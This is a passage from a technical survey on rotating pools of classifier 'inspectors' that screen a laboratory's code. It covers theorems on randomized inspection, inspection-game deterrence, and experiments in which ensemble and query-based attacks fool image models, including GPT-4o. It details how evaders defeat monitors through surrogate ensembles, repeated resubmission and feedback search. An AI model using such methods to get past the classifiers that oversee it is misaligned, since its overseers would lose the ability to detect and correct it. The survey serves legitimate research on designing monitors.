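| What the evader can do | Share of cases | Missed if A always inspects | Missed if B always inspects | Missed with equal drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either A or B, but never both with one change | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Fool both with one change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
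| Fool only A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fool only B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fool neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Rotation gains most in the top row, where the evader must guess which inspector will come up. Let s be the share of these cases, and r_A and r_B the two risks, with A the better inspector. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that rotation beats A alone if, and only if,

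s > r_B − r_A.

In that case it is always best to draw each inspector half the time, and the risk is ½(r_A + r_B − s). For the pool in the table this is ½(0.6 + 0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5. If r_A and r_B stayed the same but s were only 0.05, drawing each half the time would give a risk of 0.625. This is higher than A's 0.6, so the defender should use A every time.

Suppose the defender always uses A, then gives B a small share t of the inspections. In the top-row cases, the evader keeps attacking A and now fails whenever B is used, which lowers the risk by t × s. But B is worse than A overall, which raises the risk by t × (r_B − r_A). If the reduction is larger than the increase, the defender should keep shifting inspections to B until it does half of them. Beyond that point, the evader would attack B in the top-row cases, and any further shift would increase the risk.

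This result means there is no need to finely tune the odds between two inspectors. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) had shown that a mixture can beat any single classifier, but in its theory the evader is penalized for making larger changes. The defence built on that theory used one classifier 90% of the time and the other 10%. Without the penalty, that split can never be the only best choice. The second classifier also had an adversarial risk of 1, so the gap between the two risks was large. Dbouk and Shanbhag, and another team independently, had already broken that defence.

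A high transfer rate reduces s. Suppose two inspectors have the same risk r, are vulnerable in the same cases, and can both be fooled by a single change in a fraction t of those cases. Then s = (1 − t)r, and the theorem gives a risk of r(1 + t)/2. Rotation lowers the risk by 40% if t is 0.2, but by only 10% if t is 0.8. Transfer experiments usually understate t because they test attacks made on one model, whereas an evader with access to both inspectors can search for changes that fool both. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider it very difficult in practice to make s large compared with the risks, although the pools they trained did gain something from rotation, as a later section reports.

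### Larger pools

For a pool of M inspectors in order of risk, from r₁ for the best to r_M for the worst, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no drawing rule can bring the risk below the smallest of

r₁, r₂/2, r₃/3, …, r_M/M.

The limit comes from the most favorable pool possible for the defender, in which no change fools two inspectors at once and, whenever a better inspector is vulnerable, every worse one is too. If the defender picks among the best k inspectors with equal probability, at least one of them is vulnerable in a share r_k of cases. In each of those cases, the defender has a 1/k chance of picking the inspector the evader prepared for, so the risk is r_k/k.

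Rotating among five inspectors with a risk of 0.6 each could at best reduce the risk to 0.12. Weak inspectors contribute much less. If the best inspector has a risk of 0.2 and three others have 0.9, the values for the best one, two, three and four inspectors are 0.2, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.225, so the defender cannot improve on using the best inspector alone. The defender would need at least four of the weak inspectors before rotation could possibly help, even if no attack transferred. With two inspectors, rotation cannot help if one has more than twice the risk of the other.

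Rotation is also guaranteed to do no worse than the worst inspector in the pool. By contrast, Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a panel that averages its members' scores can be easier to fool than any single member, though this does not mean that panels are more vulnerable in general.

For three inspectors, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that one of ten sets of odds is always optimal. The defender can use one inspector every time, draw equally between two of them or among all three, or give one inspector half of the cases and the others a quarter each. The MTDeep mix of 27%, 6% and 67% is not on this list. It is best only because the evader in that game has to use the same attack on every digit. Larger pools have too many candidates to list, so Dbouk and Shanbhag instead attack the pool repeatedly, each time lowering the odds of drawing the inspectors that failed most often. This finds the best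 odds if the attack is as good as any evader's, but a weak attack would give the defender the wrong odds and an underestimate of the risk.

### The floor that no draw removes

All of these results rest on a simpler one. In a given case, each permitted change fools some set of inspectors, and the evader's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of drawing those inspectors. The evader picks the change with the largest sum. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the risk of the rotation is the average of that largest sum over all cases.

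Under equal drawing, every inspector has probability 1/M, so the sum is just the number of inspectors fooled, divided by M. Let N be the largest number of inspectors that one change can fool in a given case. The risk is then

E[N] / M,

where E[N] is the average of N over all cases. In the table for inspectors A and B, N is 2 in a fifth of the cases, 1 in three-fifths and 0 in the rest. Its average is 1, and dividing by 2 gives the same risk of 0.5.

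The formula also shows where rotation stops helping. If one change fools every inspector in the pool, their probabilities of being drawn add up to 1, so the evader is certain to succeed however the defender sets the odds. The risk therefore can't fall below the share of such cases, which the defender can reduce only by changing the inspectors or what they examine. Suppose that, in a pool of five, one change can fool all five inspectors in 20% of cases, a change can fool at most two in 50%, and no change fools any inspector in the remaining 30%. The average of N is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the risk is 2/5 = 0.4.

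If the defender enlarges this pool to 100 inspectors, and the evader can still fool all of them in the first group and only two in the second, the risk falls to 0.21. It can never fall below 0.2. Adding a single inspector that resists the changes that fool all the rest would remove the floor entirely. Under equal drawing, though, it would lower the original pool's risk only from 0.4 to 0.33, if the evader could still fool at most two inspectors in the second group. (A violation that every inspector misses without any disguise also belongs to the floor, since the evader can leave it as it is. A later section covers how often models share such errors.)

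The MTDeep matrix gives a lower limit on the floor for its pool. After the attack built on the fully connected network, the convolutional network still read 47.54% of digits correctly, the recurrent one 24.08% and the fully connected one 1.96%. Even if no two networks were right about the same digit, they read at most 73.58% correctly between them. At least 26.4% of the digits must therefore have been misread by all three. The attack was built on only one network, so an evader who targeted all three would almost certainly raise this figure.

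### Audits and gates

So far each case has faced only one randomly drawn inspector. With repeated inspections, the value of rotation depends on whether the evader has to pass every time or only once. If an audit re-examines a laboratory's archived code every month, the evader has to pass every time, because a single flag would expose the violation. A gate might instead require a laboratory to get its code past an inspector before running it on a large computing cluster. If the laboratory can resubmit rejected code freely, it needs to pass only once.

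The next table gives the laboratory's chance of success over ten inspections, each with a fresh and independent draw from five equally likely inspectors.

| Inspectors that the conduct fools | Audit: must pass all ten | Gate: must pass at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.89 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.107 | over 0.9999 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

In an audit where each check uses an inspector drawn at random from five, conduct that fools four of them goes undetected with probability 0.8 in one draw and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 in ten. At a gate, conduct that fools only one of the five is stopped in all ten draws with the same probability, 0.107, so it gets through at least once with probability 0.89.

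For audits, the average risk per inspection can be misleading. Two pools of five inspectors can both have a risk of 0.8 but perform very differently over repeated audits. In the first pool, every disguised violation fools exactly four inspectors. In the second, 80% of violations fool all five and the other 20% fool none. After ten audits, about 11% of violations survive in the first pool and 80% in the second. Repeated audits can reduce survival only to the share of violations that fool every inspector.

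The audit calculation assumes that the violation stays in place for later inspectors to find, and that the laboratory cannot retry with a better disguise or use any feedback it gets. If the defender instead goes through all five inspectors in random order before repeating any, conduct that fools four of them is certain to be caught within five audits. But a laboratory that can see which inspectors have already been used can work out which one is last, and if it can also change its conduct between audits, it can prepare for that one.

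### What a penalty adds

Whether a laboratory will cheat depends on its survival probability, what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Inspection games model this choice. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces the field from arms control problems in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance. One of the field's themes is leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it, as the defender does when it publishes its drawing probabilities.

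Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition for deterrence. Let β be the probability that a violation escapes detection, d the gain from an undetected violation and b the penalty for a detected one. Legal conduct earns 0, and a violation earns dβ − b(1 − β) on average, so compliance pays if

β < b / (b + d).

If conduct fools four of five inspectors, its probability β of passing a single random inspection is 0.8, and the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter it. After ten audits, β falls to 0.107, and a penalty of about 0.12 times the gain is enough. If the conduct fools all five inspectors, β is 1 and no penalty deters it. Rotation can therefore replace harsh penalties, which states may find hard to agree on, but only for conduct that at least one inspector would catch.

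False alarms weaken this deterrence because a laboratory that complies may still be punished, which makes compliance less attractive compared with cheating. Avenhaus shows that β must then be lower still. Frequent audits increase the risk. If each inspector wrongly flags honest work 2% of the time, an honest laboratory has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in ten audits. One inspector that often raises false alarms would harm everybody, even if the defender seldom draws it.

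The draw must also be hard to anticipate. Avenhaus describes ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, passengers dodge fares just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks, and the frequency of checks in Munich was close to the recommended one. Avenhaus attributes part of the shortfall to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognized the inspectors before being checked. An inspected laboratory could likewise recognize which inspector had been drawn, while it could still change what it submits, if the inspectors ask for different files or take different amounts of time.

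Another of his models quantifies the value of this kind of secrecy. It has one surprise inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end that always finds a violation, and the gain from cheating grows with the time until detection. Suppose the surprise inspection never misses a violation that has already begun and never raises a false alarm. If the inspected party can see when this inspection happens, the penalty needed to deter cheating must exceed half of what a year-long violation would bring. The formulas give a threshold of about 37% if the party cannot see it. The rate is higher for a visible inspection because the party can wait for it to pass and then start cheating.

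### Evaders who can simply try again

At a gate, randomness can help an evader that can keep trying until it passes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier gets an input right with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless p is 1. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same input achieves nothing. The evader needs no skill or access to the model and only has to see whether it has passed.

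They tested this with a defence called randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. They also made a deterministic version that uses the same noise each time. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test photograph and used the results to simulate repeated attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the randomized version classified fewer photographs correctly every time, and its accuracy fell below that of the deterministic version. This happened even with the 100 copies per answer that the defence's designers recommend. The photographs had no adversarial changes, so repetition alone produced the extra errors. Rotation is probably more vulnerable to repeated attempts, because each verdict comes from one inspector instead of a majority vote.

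Lucas and colleagues go further and advise designers to avoid randomness whenever possible, but their evidence is mixed. For two of the three defences they studied, replacing random noise with fixed noise made little or no difference against an attacker with full access. The third defence adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise, 83% with two alternating noise patterns, and 67% with fixed noise. The researchers stress that most of the protection remains without randomness, but the loss of 21 percentage points is substantial, and alternating between two patterns recovered most of it. Some of the difference may not be real, because randomness makes it harder for a tester to find the best attack. A defender testing a rotating pool faces the same difficulty.

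Their argument assumes that attempts take little effort and carry no risk, but a penalty for failure changes the outcome. Suppose an attempt fools one inspector in five, and the laboratory gains d if it succeeds and loses b if it fails. An attempt is then worth 0.2d − 0.8b on average, which is negative when the penalty exceeds a quarter of the gain. Even a mild penalty for each rejected submission would therefore discourage repeated attempts, though it would also fall on honest laboratories whenever an inspector rejected good code by mistake.

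Another remedy is to draw an inspector once and send every resubmission to the same one. Conduct that fools one inspector in five then gets through with probability 0.2, no matter how often the laboratory tries. The defender has to decide what counts as a resubmission, or the laboratory could change one comment in a file and get a new draw. Assigning one inspector to a whole project would prevent this, but the laboratory would then receive many verdicts from the same inspector, which is what a level 4 evader needs to train a surrogate.

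How long to keep an inspector is therefore a separate question. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) model it in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* for computer systems that switch between configurations, such as different operating systems. Every switch carries a penalty for the defender, and every attack takes a random amount of time to succeed. If the defender switches after a time τ and the attack takes a time ξ, the attacker benefits only for the remaining τ − ξ, or not at all if ξ is longer than τ. The attacker always learns the previous configuration but not the current one. The defender chooses both which configuration to switch to and when to switch.

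If a laboratory needs three weeks to learn how to evade an inspector, a defender who changes inspectors every two weeks replaces each one before the laboratory succeeds, while one who changes every two months is exposed for more than half of each period. Rotation protects less when old inspectors return, because a laboratory could keep the disguise that worked and reuse it immediately. The model leaves this out by assuming that attack times follow the same distribution each time a configuration returns. To maintain its protection, the defender would have to retrain its inspectors or keep adding new ones.

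The law may also restrict random verdicts. Under rotation, two laboratories could submit identical code and receive different results because they drew different inspectors. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their data to get a better decision from a classifier. It gives conditions under which the best randomized classifier resists such manipulation better than the best deterministic one, but notes that existing regulations in some fields may limit the use of randomized classifiers.

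## Experiments: attacks built against many image models at once

A disguise tuned on a copy of one inspector may exploit a quirk that only that inspector has. If a laboratory adjusts its code against ten different models at once, exploiting a quirk of one model helps little, and the changes that survive mostly exploit weaknesses the ten share. A model the laboratory has never seen may well have those weaknesses too. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers since 2016, building attacks against as many as 64 surrogate models at a time.

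### Attacking the average model

Suppose the evader has T surrogates, f₁ to f_T, and wants them to give the answer y to an altered version x of an original input x₀. For a laboratory, y would be "pass". The evader solves

minimize over x: (1/T) · Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x), y), with no pixel of x more than ε away from x₀.

L is the loss, which is low when a model assigns y a high probability. The evader computes the gradient of this average, moves x a small step in the direction that lowers it, clips any pixel change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. An evader that will accept any wrong answer maximizes the average loss for the correct answer instead.

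Ideally, the evader would minimize the expected loss over every model that might be the inspector. It cannot compute that loss, so it uses its surrogates as a sample of those models. Similarly, in ordinary training, a network learns from a sample of cases in the hope that what it learns holds for new ones. In the attack, the surrogates correspond to the training cases, and a held-out model serves as the test.

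The average loss can be low even if x does badly against one surrogate out of ten, as long as it does very well against the other nine. A cautious evader can instead minimize the largest of the T losses, which directs its effort at whichever surrogate x fools least. Most of the experiments below use some form of average.

A level 2 evader can run the same calculation on the inspectors themselves, weighting each loss by the probability of drawing that inspector. In an ensemble experiment, success on the models used to build the attack therefore indicates how well a level 2 evader could do against a rotating pool of those models. Success on held-out models indicates how well an evader with only surrogates could do.

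### The first ensemble attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested attacks on five networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were versions of ResNet, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The researchers picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they altered these to fool one network, each of the others misclassified 61% to 95% of them. But when they altered them to make one network give a particular wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time, and larger changes did not help.

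They then built each attack on four networks and tested it on the fifth. Attacks designed to cause any error made the fifth network misread 94% to 100% of the photographs. Attacks designed to produce a chosen label succeeded on 11% of photographs when the fifth network was GoogLeNet and on 38% to 46% when it was one of the ResNets. A typical pixel moved by about 17 of 255 brightness levels in the first kind of attack and by about 30 in the second, whereas later studies mostly allow no pixel to move by more than 8 or 16.

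The outcome was even worse for inspectors the attacker already knew. When any wrong answer counted as a success, none of the four networks used to build the attack classified a single photograph correctly, so rotating among those four would not have helped.

An inspector with only two verdicts can give only one wrong answer, so the results of attacking it would probably fall between those for causing any error and those for causing a chosen label.

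Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of the five networks were almost perpendicular. A defender who compared gradients to select a varied pool would have judged these networks suitable, yet their decision boundaries lay close together and attacks crossed them all. This fits the theory of gradient similarity, in which low similarity protects only if the models are also smooth. The near-perpendicular gradients still hindered crude attacks. A single step along the ensemble's gradient was no better at producing a chosen label than a step along one network's gradient, and attacks needed a hundred small steps to find changes that worked.

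Finally, they submitted altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service whose models, training data and list of labels they did not know. Among photographs altered to receive a chosen label, 57% of those built on VGG-16 alone misled the service, compared with 76% of those built on four networks. The service gave a label close to the chosen one for 2% of the VGG-16 photographs and 18% of the four-network photographs. The researchers judged these matches by eye, and the four-network photographs were also more heavily altered, so the extra networks may not account for all of the gain.

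### One pattern for many images

The universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues date from the same year. Each was built on a single network but had to work on thousands of photographs, which also discourages reliance on narrow quirks. No pattern changed any pixel by more than 10 levels. On the networks they were made for, the patterns changed 84% of answers on average. Across all 30 pairings of a pattern with a different network, they changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of answers, with an average of 52%.

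Transfer was not symmetrical. The VGG-16 pattern changed GoogLeNet's answer on 56.5% of photographs, while the GoogLeNet pattern changed VGG-16's answer on 39.2%. Anybody testing a pool of models therefore has to run attacks in both directions. If a defender picked one of the six networks uniformly at random, an evader who added the VGG-16 pattern to every photograph would succeed 65% of the time. An evader with access to several of the networks could build one pattern using many photographs and all of those networks, and would probably do better.

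Blocking known patterns offers limited protection, because each network has many. The researchers obtained five patterns for GoogLeNet, nearly perpendicular to one another, by shuffling the training photographs. They also retrained VGG-F on photographs carrying ten of its own patterns. A new pattern made for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of its answers, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

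### How much more surrogates help

For years researchers seldom used more than four or five surrogates. A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 from public libraries, covering about two dozen families of design. Their seven targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. They took 100 photographs, allowed each pixel to move by at most 8 levels, and tried to make the targets see a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. For each test they drew between one and 64 surrogates at random. The success rate on the targets followed

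success rate = α · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C also varied with the chosen label and the settings of the attack. Individual results typically lay about five or six percentage points off the fitted line, and they scattered most when T was small, since a lot then depended on which surrogates came up.

The line has to flatten as success approaches 100%. When the team counted any wrong answer as a success, the attacks reached that limit so quickly that the team had to cut the permitted change to 2 levels to see a line at all.

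The team also proved that the attack approaches the best possible one as the number of surrogates, T, grows, if the surrogates and the inspector are independent draws from the same population. The expected shortfall in loss is about D/(2T), where D is the number of values in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives a shortfall above 1,000, whereas the measured losses ran from about 0 to 10. The theorem gives a reason to expect more surrogates to help, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

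When an evader averages gradients over dozens of surrogate models, the gradients point in nearly unrelated directions. They increasingly cancel as more surrogates are added, until the attack makes almost no progress. The team avoided this with the common weakness attack, which favours changes where the surrogates' gradients agree. With a more basic method, success still rose with the number of surrogates, but it stayed lower.

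Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, provide figures for a worked example. With four surrogates, a standard attack that accepted any error fooled eight unseen targets on 72.6% of photographs on average. With 20 surrogates it fooled them on 93.2%. Going from four to 20 takes log₂(20/4) = 2.32 doublings, so each doubling added about 20.6/2.32 = 8.9 percentage points. If the logarithmic relation held exactly, the success rates would be:

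| Surrogates | Success rate on unseen targets | Photographs still read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 27% |
| 8 | 81% | 19% |
| 16 | 90% | 10% |
| 32 | 99% | 1% |

A line fits any two measurements, so the table illustrates the relation without testing it. The last row is probably too high, since Yang and colleagues saw gains slow beyond about 20 surrogates. Still, the evader needs four extra models for the first nine points, eight for the next nine and 16 after that, and for image classifiers it can download all of them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports gains from extra surrogates for every attack it compares, on eight convolutional networks and nine transformers.

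Computing power is not a major obstacle either. Yang and colleagues used a new random set of four surrogates at each step instead of all 20. This cut the computation to about a fifth, and the attack still fooled the targets on 88.4% of photographs. Altering 1,000 photographs took about six minutes.

The surrogates need not be very different from one another. Attacks built on four networks from the same family had average success rates between 65.6% (VGG networks) and 76.5% (DenseNets), compared with 78.5% for attacks built on one network from each of four families. The DenseNet figure is somewhat inflated because one of the four surrogates was also one of the eight targets. Even so, the single-family attacks did surprisingly well, which suggests that other families share much of what the networks in one family have in common.

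As the 2024 team added surrogates, the alterations began to resemble the chosen object. When they let pixel values change by up to 64 levels, fur appeared in the photographs altered to show cats and antlers in those altered to show deer. This fits the view that some weaknesses come from real parts of objects. It may also mean that alterations that fool many models are harder to hide from people.

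Using more surrogates also helped against defended targets, even though none of the surrogates was defended. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that a larger ensemble raised success by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 30% against DiffPure, which cleans each image with an image generator. With 12 image encoders as surrogates and a limit of 16 levels, they also got GPT-4o to mention a cat in its descriptions of 99% of altered photographs, and a car in 52% (see the section on language models for more on models that read both images and text).

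### What a little feedback adds

All of these attacks leave the evader guessing until it submits its work. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, let it learn from the target's answers. Their evader has 20 surrogates and gives each a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. It minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ · L(fᵢ(x), y) and then adjusts the weights as follows:

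1. It starts with equal weights, builds an altered image and submits it.
2. If the attack fails, it picks one surrogate and builds two new images, one with that surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered.
3. It submits both, keeps the weights that brought the target closer to the wanted answer, and moves on to the next surrogate.
4. It stops as soon as an image succeeds, or after 50 queries.

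The evader searches over only 20 numbers, because the surrogates have already narrowed the possible changes to promising ones. In effect, the evader learns from the target's answers which surrogates it most resembles. Against three target networks, the search produced the chosen label on 95.9% to 99.7% of photographs, with an average of 1.8 to 3.0 queries each. The two strongest rival methods needed 70 to 101 queries on average and succeeded less often. All the attacks could change pixels by up to 16 levels.

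In a test on VGG-19, the first image succeeded 54% of the time, before the attack had received any feedback. The search then raised this to 96% within 50 queries. An inspected laboratory would have to rely on the 54% success rate in an audit, but could reach 96% at a gate that let it resubmit freely.

This search needs the target's numerical scores, but an inspector might return only "pass" or "flag". To handle such inspectors, Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, now as a stand-in for the real target, and saved every image it produced. They then submitted the saved images to other networks in order until one worked. This succeeded almost every time on five of six networks. On the sixth, a large vision transformer called ViT-L-16 that was unlike most of the surrogates, the first image worked only 18% of the time and the full sequence 63%.

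The scored search changed the top label for 91 of 100 photographs on Google's commercial image service. It used 2.9 queries on average and changed pixel values by at most 12 levels.

Each of these targets was a single fixed model. If the defender drew a new inspector for every submission, the two images in step 3 could go to different inspectors, and the difference between their scores would partly depend on which inspectors were drawn. Rotation might therefore slow this search considerably. It would help less against the saved sequence, because there the evader makes no comparisons and only has to keep trying.

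### Success rates in 2026

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues helps show how much the number of surrogates matters. It uses 1,000 photographs and a limit of 16 levels throughout. The table shows how often four vision transformers misread photographs altered using only convolutional networks as surrogates.

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, one surrogate | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
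| Standard method, four surrogates | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| Best ensemble method (MBA) | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| Best single-surrogate method (OPS) | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

Using four surrogates instead of one raises the standard method's average success from 23% to 54%. But OPS, which applies many random transformations and perturbations while it computes the gradient, reaches 95% with a single ResNet-50, so a defender cannot assume that an evader with one surrogate is weak. On models that read images and text, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) likewise reports 60.0% success with one surrogate, compared with 46.2% for an older method with three.

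The benchmark also shows how a level 2 evader would fare against a small pool. The standard four-surrogate attack made each of the four networks it was built on err on 99.4% to 100% of photographs. The shares that the four networks classified correctly add up to at most 1.2%, so no rule for drawing inspectors from this pool could catch more than 1.2% of the photographs.

Attacks that aim for a chosen label remain harder than attacks that accept any wrong label. The standard ensemble attack produced the chosen label on fewer than 1% of photographs for each of the four transformers. The best single-surrogate method, which learns which image transformations to use at each step, produced it on 41.5% of photographs for ViT and 84.3% for Swin.

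Success rates against defended models may overstate an attack's effect. Nearly every attack in the benchmark scores about 40% or more against an adversarially trained network, including attacks that barely transfer to anything else. The success rate counts every wrong answer, so these scores probably include many photographs that the network misclassifies without any attack. OPS reaches 60.9%, but perhaps only about 20 points of that come from the attack.

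Wang and colleagues found several faults in earlier comparisons. Many papers left out strong existing attacks, or compared their method only with a weaker category of attack. AdaMSI-FGM, for instance, averages 39.9% across the benchmark, while the older VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%. Some researchers tested images with fractional pixel values, which an evader could not save as an ordinary picture file. Others raised their success rates by computing many more gradients per image without reporting the extra computation.

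The number of surrogates can also change which method looks best. With only four surrogates, the common weakness attack, which the 2024 team relied on for large ensembles, does worse than plain averaging on all four transformers. A pool that withstands a method tested with a few surrogates may not withstand the same method with 64.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inspectors

In most of these experiments, an "unseen" model is one that was not used to build the attack. It was usually still a public network trained on ImageNet, like the surrogates. The 64 surrogates in the 2024 study included several transformers, so the Swin targets, also transformers, were a fairly familiar kind of model. The team acknowledges that such models are not the independent draws its theorem assumes.

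There is better evidence that attacks transfer between model designs. All 20 of Yang and colleagues' surrogates were convolutional, yet increasing the number used from four to 20 raised success on a plain vision transformer from 54.7% to 85.5%. That gain of about 13 points per doubling was larger than the average across targets, where success was already closer to 100%. Choosing a transformer as the inspector because evaders have mostly convolutional surrogates would therefore give only temporary protection. The tests on Clarifai and Google's service extend this evidence because the attackers did not know what data the companies had used, though both services were still built to classify ordinary photographs.

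These experiments don't cover inspectors built on a different principle, such as a set of decision trees or a model that reads electricity records instead of code. Adding more image networks as surrogates tells the evader nothing about other kinds of models. The evader also has to find the surrogates. Cai and colleagues list their need for a varied ensemble as a limitation for tasks other than image classification, because fewer models may be available for those tasks. A defender could exploit this by keeping specialized inspectors private, though the laboratory might train its own substitutes.

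The attacks also depend on inputs that the evader can change by tiny amounts in any direction. Code can't be changed this way, and neither can the files in the ensemble attacks on Gmail's file classifier, covered in a later section. A laboratory that reorganizes a whole project to hide its purpose has no gradient to follow. It could still test each version on several models and keep the one that evades the most models, but every trial would take real engineering work. Success rates on photographs give little idea of how many trials it would need.

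## Experiments: defenders who rotate models or force them apart

Rotation has worked very well in experiments where the evader prepared for only one model, but much worse where the evader prepared for the whole pool. Most of these experiments use the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the defender still classifies correctly. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% estimates the adversarial risk, based on the attack used.

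### Evaders who prepare for one model

Zhou and colleagues gave their evader full access to one network, picked at random from a pool of ten that differed only in their random starting points. The evader looked for the smallest change to each image that would produce a chosen wrong label. Zhou's team then drew a network at random from the same pool to classify the altered images. The attacked network classified none of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the one drawn afterwards got 81.6% right, close to its 84.6% on unaltered photographs. Pools of 20 and 50 networks did no better.

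The 81.6% accuracy is somewhat too high. A random draw from ten networks should pick the evader's own network one time in ten, and accuracy is then zero. Zhou and colleagues averaged ten runs, apparently with one draw per run, and the results varied so little that none of the runs can have drawn the evader's network. Including such draws at their expected rate would lower the figure to about 73%.

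An evader can do better by setting the attack to make the network give the wrong answer more confidently. At the highest setting, accuracy under random drawing fell to 58.9%, with changes to the photographs about three and a half times as large. Drawing networks at random also helped less on traffic signs than on the other images. The weights of the traffic-sign networks were less scattered. This fits the measure of diversity that Zhou and colleagues proposed, but three collections of images are too few to establish it.

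They also tried a pool that needs only one trained network, adding a little random noise to its weights before each answer. This pool classified 69.7% of the photographs correctly at the lowest confidence setting, but only 8.9% at the next one up. The noise moves the decision boundary just enough to defeat an attack that has barely crossed it. A defender therefore can't get a useful pool of inspectors by adding slight noise to copies of one.

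*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a defense for cars that all leave the factory with the same road-sign classifier. Anyone who extracts that classifier from one car can design stickers that mislead them all. With the defense, called fMTD, each car makes its own models by adding random noise to the factory model's weights and retraining the result on the original training data. Making 20 models this way took about 45 minutes on a small computer suited to a car. The evader has the factory model, the training data and the procedure, but not the random numbers, which puts it at level 3.

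Attacks built on the factory model fooled a single newly trained network of the same design 7% of the time for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and 17% for CIFAR-10. fMTD uses all 20 models as a voting panel rather than rotating them, and the vote defeated up to 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Models trained from scratch resisted attacks even better than retrained copies of the factory model, but needed up to four times as much training.

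A panel can also raise an alarm when its members disagree, which a single randomly drawn model cannot do. In one test, 20 separately trained networks disagreed about 51% of the attacked images. Of the attacked images they all agreed on, 99.5% had fooled none of them. But the strictest alarm also went off for more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

Song and colleagues reduced the number of models run per image with a method halfway between rotation and a panel. It picks three models at random and runs more only if those three disagree too much. It needed about three models per image under a simple majority rule, and about eight on average when all the answers had to match. On traffic signs, the share of attacks defeated fell by only about two percentage points. An inspectorate could do the same with its screening models, running more of them only on disputed files.

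The study tested only attacks built on the factory model. An evader who knows the procedure could make 20 retrained copies of its own and build an attack against all of them together. Additional surrogates helped attackers so much in the previous section that the 98% would probably not hold against such an attack.

### Replacing the pool

An evader with enough time may learn to get past every model in a fixed pool, so some defenders replace the models on a schedule. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes Morphence, a system from 2021, and an improved version of it. Morphence keeps a pool of ten networks. It makes each one by adding noise to a copy of a base network, then retraining the copy on images rotated or shifted in a different way. Some of the ten are also adversarially trained. After 1,000 queries, Morphence replaces all ten with a new pool. The evader either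 has full access to the base network or can query the running system.

To test the replacement, Amich and colleagues built attacks by querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on four later pools. About 87% of the attacks on handwritten digits stopped working. On CIFAR-10 only 21% did, so roughly four out of five still worked. Replacing inspectors with new ones built the same way may therefore help little, and a laboratory that had learned to evade one year's pool could use most of the same methods against the next.

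The networks within a pool were also very similar. When Amich and colleagues retrained the copies on the same CIFAR-10 images, single-step attacks transferred between them 95% of the time. Retraining each copy on differently transformed images only reduced this to 86%. Hardening some of the networks lowered transfer further, but hardening all of them raised it again, because the networks became more alike.

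The original Morphence worked much better against some attacks than others. Against the kind of smallest-change attack that Zhou and colleagues used, it classified 41% to 45% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 1% for a single hardened network. Against a repeated-gradient attack, it classified only 10% correctly, which is no better than guessing and worse than the hardened network's 14%. This is partly because the attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, roughly ten times the usual limit for these photographs.

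The other part is that Morphence gives each image to whichever network is most confident about it, rather than choosing a network at random. The evader's image therefore in effect determined which network inspected it, and almost all the images from the repeated-gradient attack went to networks that were not hardened. The 2022 version first checks for unusual-looking images and sends them to the hardened networks. This raised accuracy to between 28% and 52%, depending on how sensitive the check was, but an evader who knew about the check could try to pass it as well. Evaders can't influence a random draw this way if it doesn't depend on what they submit.

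### Evaders who face the whole pool

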